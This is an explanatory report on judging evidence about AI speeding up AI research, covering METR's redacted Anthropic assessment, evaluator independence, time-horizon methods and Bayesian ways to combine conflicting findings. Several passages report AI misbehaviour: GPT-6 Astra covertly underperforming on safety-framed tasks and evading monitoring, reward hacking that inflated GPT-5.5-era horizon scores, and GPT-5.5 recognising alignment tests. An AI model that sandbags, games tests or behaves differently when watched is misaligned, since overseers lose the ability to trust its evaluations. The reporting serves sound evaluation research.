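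The benchmark scores are therefore good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that it doubled. METR also based its overall judgment on evidence it couldn't publish. Even with that evidence, the team wasn't unanimous, and it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

A company's progress can also speed up because it buys more chips, hires better people or finds a good idea, so faster progress doesn't prove that AI is the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably been important in late 2025. By October 2026, its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

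If progress had doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. That factor would be 1.24 with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and 2.6 with its upper figure of 3. These calculations treat the 80% as exact, although METR called it substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In a third comment, which dprkay quotes from METR's assessment, a researcher gave a "favored interpretation" of the data, but Anthropic redacted it, so readers can see only that it was a factor other than AI.

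So far, AI seems to speed up research mainly by helping people. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. The need for human involvement fits the outside tests, in which agents handled experiments well but made poor decisions about a whole project.

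### What Anthropic removed

METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing in general terms what it had seen but couldn't discuss, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

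According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who oversees its safety policy, repeated on social media the company's reason for the redactions, that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of its conclusions. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," McCandlish wrote.

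Readers have to trust that Anthropic's internal scores and records are accurate, and that it gave METR a fair selection of them. They have to trust METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration, because almost all of its reasons are hidden, and also its report that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

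Experts might still disagree about the speedup even if all the hidden evidence were published. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Toner and colleagues warned in their workshop report on automated AI research that new data might not settle such disputes, because people with different views start from different assumptions about how AI research works. They still thought better access to the data would be valuable.

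Some evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's records. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models were improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research, which makes a large effect inside Anthropic more believable. But an outsider who tests a model's skills can't tell how often Anthropic's researchers use them, or whether the researchers would have done the work anyway.

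### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic has often asked its employees how much AI speeds them up. The median answer for Claude Opus 4.6 was about two times, according to Todd. For Claude Mythos, the geometric mean (an average that limits the effect of very high answers) was about four times. By October 2026, staff who voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls gave an average answer of about twelve times for the company's best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

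People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Yet the developers thought afterward that it had cut their time by 20%.

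The developers in METR's study believed that AI had cut the time their work took by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. They therefore overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about eightfold rather than the twelvefold they estimated. But the error could easily be different for other people, newer models and other kinds of work, so METR's result is more useful as a warning about such estimates than as a way to correct them.

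*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR study, which began in August 2025 and was meant to update the trial with more developers and newer tools. Its data were unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

A trial like this can miss most of the benefit. Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 75% on half of their tasks and by 10% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 42.5%. If the developer submits only the second half to the trial, to avoid the risk of having to do the first half by hand, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. So METR no longer has a sound trial showing that newer models slow developers down, but it also lacks a precise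 estimate of how much they help.

Questions about speed are also ambiguous. A researcher who runs ten experiments in the time that one used to take is ten times faster at running experiments. But if nine of them weren't worth doing before, the ten together may be much less than ten times as valuable as the one. In a survey, METR (2026) asked separately about increases in the speed and value of people's work. It called surveys "flawed but useful" and considered people's difficulty with complex numerical questions the most serious flaw.

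Averages can be misleading as well. *wunan's Shortform* quotes an online thread about an Anthropic system card. According to the thread, the median speedup among heavy users was two times, but the mean was more than three. A few very enthusiastic people can cause such a gap. If eight of ten people answer "two times" and the other two answer "eight times", the median is 2 and the mean is 3.2.

Records of code don't depend on people's memory, but they can also mislead. Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise in code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the rise still implied a substantial gain, though this was a personal opinion and others at METR disagree. Kwa found that if new lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than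 doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

Suppose, as a simple illustration, that research output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises to √8, or about 2.8, times its old level. If each line is also worth half as much as before, output only doubles. The result therefore depends on the quality of the code, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

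| Increase | What it describes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 times | How much faster staff felt in their own work in October 2026 | Informal polls at Anthropic |
| 8 times | Code per engineer per day in spring 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | Anthropic's code records |
| 1.9 times | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier trend | METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores |
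| About 1.8 times | AI's own effect on the pace of progress | METR's guess of 80%, applied to a doubling |

### From faster people to faster progress

The largest and smallest figures in the table can both be right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the Anthropic project and hadn't seen the unredacted assessment.

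Models improve mainly because companies use more training compute and researchers find methods that get more out of it. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, researchers have to find better methods three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods account for two thirds of progress, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three, because the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

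Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these are equally important, and computing power doesn't grow any faster, labor has to increase by the square of the desired speedup. Making the search two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labor. Cotra then raised the estimate to around ten times as much because researchers who move faster run out of easy ideas sooner.

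That is close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported, and an adjusted figure of eight would fall within the range of four to nine. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since Cotra says the necessary speedup could be much higher or lower. Different assumptions about how much experiments matter would change it a lot.

The comparison casts more doubt on Anthropic's earlier reasoning. When staff reported a fourfold speedup with Mythos, the company argued that doubling overall progress would take a speedup of about fortyfold. If METR is right that progress has since roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, a much smaller speedup was enough. If the staff exaggerated, the true speedup was even further below fortyfold. Redwood Research's guess of about fivefold now looks closer, at least for the start of an acceleration.

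### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly responsible, rather than more compute or other inputs.

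In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it. METR's reviewers thought it only plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 already met the threshold.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Suppose a company's models gained 12 points a year in the first half of the earlier period, 18 points a year in the second half, and 28.5 points in the latest year. Recent progress would be 1.9 times the earlier average but only about 1.6 times the faster earlier rate. METR acknowledged that an unusually slow earlier period could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

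Whether Anthropic meets the policy's threshold also depends on whether AI has to cause the whole doubling. As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic appears to meet it if total progress has doubled and automation is the main reason. A stricter reading counts only AI's own contribution, which METR's rough figures put at a factor of 1.8, just short of a doubling.

Later that month, according to Zinner, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, partly because of the acceleration it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it covers expected as well as observed progress.

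METR thought Anthropic's public statement in August understated the speedup. Companies sometimes have reasons to play down what their models can do, and a reader who automatically discounted Anthropic's claims would have ended up further from METR's estimate. But METR found the problem by comparing the public report with Anthropic's private figures, so its correction is better evidence about what the company chose to tell the public than about how well it measures its own progress. Outsiders with only the public report and the released models couldn't have made that comparison.

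## How independent and how accurate the outside checkers are

Many outside checks, like METR's at Anthropic, depend on an agreement in which the company supplies something the checker can't get elsewhere. Checkers also make mistakes, and these often cause them to underestimate models.

### What the checkers depend on

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it would stay solvent even if it lost one company's goodwill.

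METR would find its work harder without the AI companies, which give it "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Free tokens don't fit that standard well. METR could presumably buy many of them, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

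Companies also control which of their secrets METR can publish. For its report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR gave each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but "had no editorial control". METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise. Anthropic redacted far more from the November assessment. Similar terms can therefore produce a nearly complete account or a mostly hidden one, depending on how sensitive the subject is.

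In October 2026 six METR employees started working in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that METR works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Ties like these would probably require an accounting firm to decline an audit.

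METR has criticized Anthropic despite the ties. After METR faulted the February risk report, Anthropic still gave it more access, and METR then criticized the August report too. METR staff also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, and reported new vulnerabilities in both.

This is decent evidence that METR doesn't simply flatter companies to get invited back. But in both reviews of automated research METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and it has admitted that its need for good relations affected how hard it resisted redactions. A finding that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model would be a harder test of the relationship. Gyges is also right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

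Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a lot of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

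Other checkers have different backers and different weak points.

| Checker | Funding | Models tested | Tie or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; a small contract with the European AI Office | Public models, and internal ones by agreement | Free tokens from companies, which can redact non-public information |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | Mainly public models | OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions |
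| UK AI Security Institute | British government | More than 30 frontier systems | Keeps details of its most sensitive tests secret |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Models from cooperating companies | Works with companies on voluntary terms |
| Artificial Analysis | Private company | 74 models in its ranking | Chooses the tests in its own index |
| Princeton's CRUX project | Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences | Public models | Free OpenAI credits for testing GPT-5.6 Sol |

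The checkers are also less independent of one another than the table suggests. The UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, and six of the institute's staff coauthored the Princeton shadow evaluations. Schmidt Sciences helped fund both METR and the Princeton study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch's method for putting many benchmarks on one scale. METR later used Anthropic's version of that scale to assess the company, and Denain now works at METR.

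Some overlap between these groups is normal in a field with few qualified people. But when two of them agree, they may share a method or an assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

### Why outside results often come out too low

Outside testers with less money or less experience with a model than its developer may underestimate what it can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Even an honest tester using the smaller budget would have understated what a well-funded attacker could do.

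The Princeton team (Kirgis and colleagues) found that its scaffold, OpenClaw, clashed with a security feature in Claude's output and crashed. The team fixed this by resetting the session and pointing the agent back to its files, but the agent lost some of its working context each time. There were 14 resets in one project and five in the other. The team doesn't think the resets mattered much, because both papers failed in similar ways. The project with 14 resets got the lower grade, but two projects are far too few to show whether the resets caused this.

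They also used a reasoning setting one step below the maximum, because the agents often timed out at the highest one. Earlier trial runs without reasoning had produced much worse writing and literature reviews, so reasoning effort clearly affected quality. In a survey before the experiments, two thirds of respondents said scaffold limitations might explain a failed run. The rerun in OpenAI's own tool makes that explanation less likely, but the team spent less time tuning that setup.

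METR has faced a similar complaint. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and that METR didn't test models in them. METR now lists both among the scaffolds it can choose from.

Outsiders also tend to test models that are no longer a company's best. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases. After its May 2026 update, its main chart still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, and a company's internal models are four months ahead of its public ones, even a perfectly accurate test of the public model will give a task length half that of the company's best model.

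Tests of open-ended work also have tiny samples, because experts need days to grade each result. If a model fails both of two attempts, that count alone rules out only success rates above about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. Readers can learn much more from the graders' detailed criticisms than from the count, but the criticisms depend more on the graders' judgment.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not how long the model works. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

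METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

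The smooth curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The method works well only if the suite has plenty of tasks that the model fails. If ten tasks each last eight hours and *b* is still 1, a model that completes seven has odds of success of 7 to 3, which gives a horizon of 8 × 7/3, or about 19 hours. Completing eight would raise the estimate to 32 hours, and completing nine would raise it to 72 hours, almost four times the estimate for seven.

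In 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

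The human times add more uncertainty because some of them, especially for long tasks, are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

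The time horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% across the versions of that analysis. This makes sense, because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. The growth rate is therefore better established than any single model's time horizon.

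But equal steps on the chart may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

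METR (2026) also acknowledged in a January note that its curve has too few adjustable parts to fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, when a model improves on very hard tasks, the estimate of the task length it handles 80% of the time can fall. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method.

Time horizon estimates can also be too high. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's playbook. People then read the runs and found that some successes came from reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate was about six hours.

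Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons overstate what AI can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, estimates that others extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. METR didn't measure those extrapolated horizons, and its tasks differ from real research because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its human completion times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than experienced staff would. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work, but a reader who ignores the warning could overestimate AI even when relying on an independent chart.

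Companies could also tune models to the suite. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an older version had very few tasks lasting a few hours, that many of these came from cybersecurity contests, and that the task descriptions were public. Training a model on such contests might lengthen its time horizon without making it much better at other work.

By November 2026 METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The results showed continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker performance on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

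Cost is part of why Kinniment and colleagues call these capabilities harder to measure. Having five people attempt a two-week task takes 400 hours of skilled work, and a new model may soon solve that task. Guessing how long people would take saves money but makes the result less certain. Models may take longer to master open-ended tasks, but someone has to judge the answers. When METR's staff reject an evaluation that an AI designed, outsiders can't rerun that judgment as they could an automatic test.

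### Researchers with known positions

Some core members of the Princeton team were known to doubt explosive self-improvement before they ran their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that these doubts could affect how they designed the study and read the results. Researchers make many choices in such studies, including which papers to use, how to set up the agent, and what counts as a failure of judgment. The team doesn't believe there is an unbiased way to run them.

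The core team took several steps to limit the problem. Many of the coauthors had different expectations from the core team, and the paper reports where they disagreed. For example, the core team blamed the agents' failures on a lack of creativity and judgment, while some coauthors saw poor reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea. The team gave the agents generous budgets and changed their instructions after trial runs to prevent recurring mistakes. It also published the graders' full reviews, the survey responses, and the agents' files and logs, and invited critics to collaborate on follow-up studies.

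Publishing the logs is probably the most useful of these steps, because a skeptic can read them and reach a different conclusion. But for one of the two projects, the team withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper because the human paper behind it wasn't public yet. The core team also designed the study, led the analysis of the logs and drafted the text, and one of its members was among the graders. Coauthors who disagree can challenge an interpretation, but they can't easily change the research question. When a team discloses a bias, readers learn which way the results might lean but not how far to correct them.

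METR says humanity could lose control of AI systems, and part of its purpose is to provide early warnings. Staff and donors who take that danger seriously might be quicker to believe evidence of fast progress. METR and the Princeton team therefore probably lean in opposite directions, so their findings are more informative when they agree. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR found that agents could complete large software projects when progress was easy to check, but did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgment. The shadow evaluations showed much the same pattern.

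### Mistakes that both sides can make

A company and an outside checker can also get the same wrong answer. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when the instructions presented them as safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items, versus about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model didn't openly refuse or disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

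An outside tester who tells a model that it is in a safety evaluation might get the lower score. If the company's testers use the same wording, they will get it too, and the matching results will look like confirmation. Based on OpenAI's figures, both scores would be more than a third below the model's score under the other description.

Testers can look for this by giving the model the same tasks under different descriptions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%, they would need about 490 independent graded items for each description, and more in practice because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A study of two research papers would be too small to detect such a difference.

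Rewording the task won't help if the model still recognizes it as a test. OpenAI's playbook describes an experiment by Apollo Research, an outside group that studies AI deception. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reasons to expect that a high score could block its release or lead the company to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control version. The scores are reassuring, but they don't show how the model would behave if it saw no signs of a test.

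### Proposals for stronger checks

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside testers to state what claim their test can support. Testers measuring the most a model can do should use the strongest realistic scaffold, tools and budget. Those comparing models should keep the tasks, budget and scoring the same and choose the scaffolds in advance. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. OpenAI also wants reports to give the expected cost of a success where possible. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $20 each costs about $400 per success, which a criminal might consider cheap despite the low success rate.

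The playbook also asks testers to check for reward hacking, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and to explain how these affected the score. This is good advice, and the check for reward hacking often lowers the scores of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI also asks testers to run its models in Codex at least once, which would help prevent problems like the OpenClaw crashes but would also show OpenAI's product at its best. The playbook doesn't discuss who should pay the testers or who may redact their findings.

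Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones the company selected. This could conflict with OpenAI's practice of telling testers how to get the best from its models, although an auditor could take advice on running a model and still choose the tasks independently.

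They describe four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organization. METR's autumn work at Anthropic moved partway toward this level, but METR still relied on Anthropic's own test scores for unreleased models, so the work probably fell short on the most important point.

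METR avoids the payment problem by doing its assessments for free, but its terms still let companies redact evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, receive the full report. A regulator could then check whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence, which the public can't do.

Brundage and colleagues disagree with Cotra about how to catch a bad checker. They propose an official body to audit the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Cotra would leave this to other scientists, who could read the published evidence. Cotra adds that publication would let rival companies copy good safety practices, which they can't easily share in private. But even in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Cotra considers fairly transparent, METR published its methods without the prompts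 or code. An official body could see such material, but it would first need enough qualified people who don't already work with the auditors or the companies.

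## How to weigh a company finding against an independent one that disagrees

When a company and an outside tester disagree, neither is right by default. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine studies of uneven quality. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, recommend keeping the flawed studies and estimating how far, and in which direction, each one's flaws have probably moved its result. A version of their method for claims about AI has four steps:

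1. Check that both findings measure the same thing on the same model.
2. Ask how likely each party was to publish its result if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false.
3. Estimate the direction and size of each party's likely error, and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. Combine the findings, giving more weight to the more certain one.

Most of the numbers used in this comparison are judgments, but writing them down helps two people who disagree see which number they disagree about.

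### Whether the findings conflict

Turner and colleagues first state the question exactly. For a claim about an AI model, that means naming the model version, the kind of task, the scaffold and budget, and what counts as success. They then look for two kinds of error. Internal bias comes from flaws in how a study is done, such as Anthropic's counting a missing survey answer as a "no". External bias comes from answering a somewhat different question, so even a careful test of last year's model has it if the claim is about this year's.

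A score that a company gets with its own coding product can have little internal bias but a lot of external bias for someone who plans to use a simpler scaffold. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe a similar trade-off in medicine. Randomized trials are usually rigorous, but their patients and treatments often differ from those in ordinary practice.

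Villner and Bottai also warn that an average of studies with different designs and settings describes the existing research, not any particular setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, and the average of about 81% doesn't describe its performance in either. Averaging OpenAI's figure of about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath with Epoch AI's 10% wouldn't make sense either, because they came from different versions of the model.

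### A yes-or-no claim

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company announces that its model can carry out a week-long research project without help. Before the announcement, a reader thought there was a 30% chance that the model could do this. The reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the company would make the announcement if the claim were true, and a 45% chance if it were false. The 45% is high because the claim is vague enough that a company could honestly make it after a few impressive demonstrations.

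The reader's starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The announcement is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.9/0.45), so Bayes' rule doubles the odds to 0.86, a probability of 46%.

An independent team then gives the model two such projects, and it fails both. Assume that if the claim is true, the model completes 68% of these projects in a suitable scaffold but only 45% in the one the team used. The probability that it fails both is then 0.55², or about 0.3. If the claim is false, the probability of two failures is 0.95. The odds that the claim is true fall from 0.86 to 0.86 × 0.3/0.95, or 0.27, which is a probability of 21%.

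| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Chance that the claim is true afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's announcement | 0.9 | 0.45 | 46% |
| Then two outside failures | 0.3 | 0.95 | 21% |
| Or two failures with better elicitation | 0.1 | 0.95 | 8% |
| Or at least one outside success | 0.7 | 0.05 | 92% |

With a suitable scaffold, a capable model would fail both projects only about 10% of the time (0.32²), so two failures would lower the probability to 8%. Skeptics who want a negative result to count therefore have good reason to give the model every advantage. An outside success would have changed the reader's estimate much more than the failures did, because models rarely succeed by accident and there are many reasons they can fail.

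People will probably argue most about the 0.45. A reader who thinks the company would have made the announcement whether or not the claim was true should ignore the announcement, and ends up with a 12% chance that the claim is true after the two failures. A reader who thinks the company would have announced a false claim only 20% of the time ends up at 38%. Both still think the claim is more likely false than true.

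A statement that companies rarely make can be strong evidence, because its strength depends only on how many times more likely a company is to make it when it's true than when it's false. If a company would admit a serious flaw 30% of the time when the flaw existed and 3% of the time when it didn't, an admission would multiply the odds that the flaw exists by ten. OpenAI's report that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken is this kind of evidence, since the company had recommended the benchmark.

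### Two different scores

In another invented example, a company reports that its model scored 90 on a benchmark, and an outsider gets 82 with the same model. The reader wants to know how well the model would do on a very large set of similar tasks with a good setup. The reader expects the company's score to be 2 points too high because of tuning, and the outsider's to be 3 points too low because of weaker elicitation. The corrected scores are 88 and 85, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3.

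Each corrected score is still uncertain, partly because of chance and partly because the corrections are guesses. Statisticians add these uncertainties as variances, which are squared standard errors. If the company's score has a standard error of 2 and the reader's guess about its bias has one of 4, the total variance is 4 + 16 = 20. If both figures are 3 for the outsider, the total is 9 + 9 = 18. Weighting each corrected score by the inverse of its variance gives:

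estimate = (88/20 + 85/18) / (1/20 + 1/18) ≈ 86.4

standard error = 1 / √(1/20 + 1/18) ≈ 3.1

The 95% interval runs from about 80 to 92. A reader who allowed for chance but not bias would get 87.5 with a standard error of 1.7. The estimate hardly changes, but the reader would be far too confident in it. Turner and colleagues found something similar when they applied their method to eight studies of a preventive treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Adjusting for bias made the treatment look about 10% more effective and almost tripled the variance.

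The same two scores can give a different estimate for a customer who plans to use a simple scaffold like the outsider's. For that customer, the company's score might be 6 points too high and the outsider's about right. With the same variances, the combined estimate would be 83.

The corrections are the hardest numbers to get. Turner and colleagues had experts fill in a checklist of possible flaws for each study and then mark a likely range for each bias. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) combines such judgments with data on how much similar flaws had biased earlier trials. For AI, a reader could start from past gaps between company scores and reruns, such as the 1.1-point average in Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond. A wider gap would be normal for a test of agents, where scaffolds differ more.

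Counting every company result at half weight is a poor substitute for this work because it ignores the direction of the bias, so it would be wrong for a company that was playing a capability down. Turner and colleagues reject weighting studies by a quality score partly for this reason. They also say that analysts should deal with selective publication before making these adjustments.

### What a few trials can rule out

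Outsiders often have only two or three trials of a hard task. If a model's true success rate is *p*, it fails two independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)², which equals 5% when *p* is about 78%. So two failures in two trials are compatible, at the 5% level, with a success rate as high as about 78%.

If a model fails both of two trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 78%. The result fits a low rate much better, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail both trials 81% of the time, while one with a 78% rate would do so only 5% of the time. But two failures alone can't rule out a high rate. More trials lower the limit quickly, since after *n* failures in *n* trials it is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

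| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

The formula works only if the trials are independent. In the study of follow-up papers, nine agents attempted the same fifteen tasks, and none of the 135 submissions passed. If the submissions were independent, the limit would be about 2%. If the agents tended to fail on the same tasks for the same reasons, the submissions would count as closer to fifteen trials, with a limit of 18%.

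A small number of successes gives an equally imprecise estimate of the success rate. One success in two trials rules out only rates below about 2.5%, but it does prove that the model can do the task at least sometimes. That may be all that matters for a harmful task such as hacking into a bank.

### What silence implies

Sometimes only the company or only the outsider has published a result. Economists have studied what to conclude when someone with an interest in the outcome stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises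 nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples then gains by stating the exact number.

A launch post has room for only some of a company's results, and Milgrom's version of the theory covers that case. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has many facts about a product, but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

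In the earlier example of two equally good models, the company publishes results on five of twenty benchmarks. Its model leads by about 6 points on average on those five and trails by 2 points on average on the other fifteen. The smallest published lead is typically about 3.7 points, so a reader who follows Milgrom's reasoning would assume that the model leads by less than that on each of the unpublished benchmarks.

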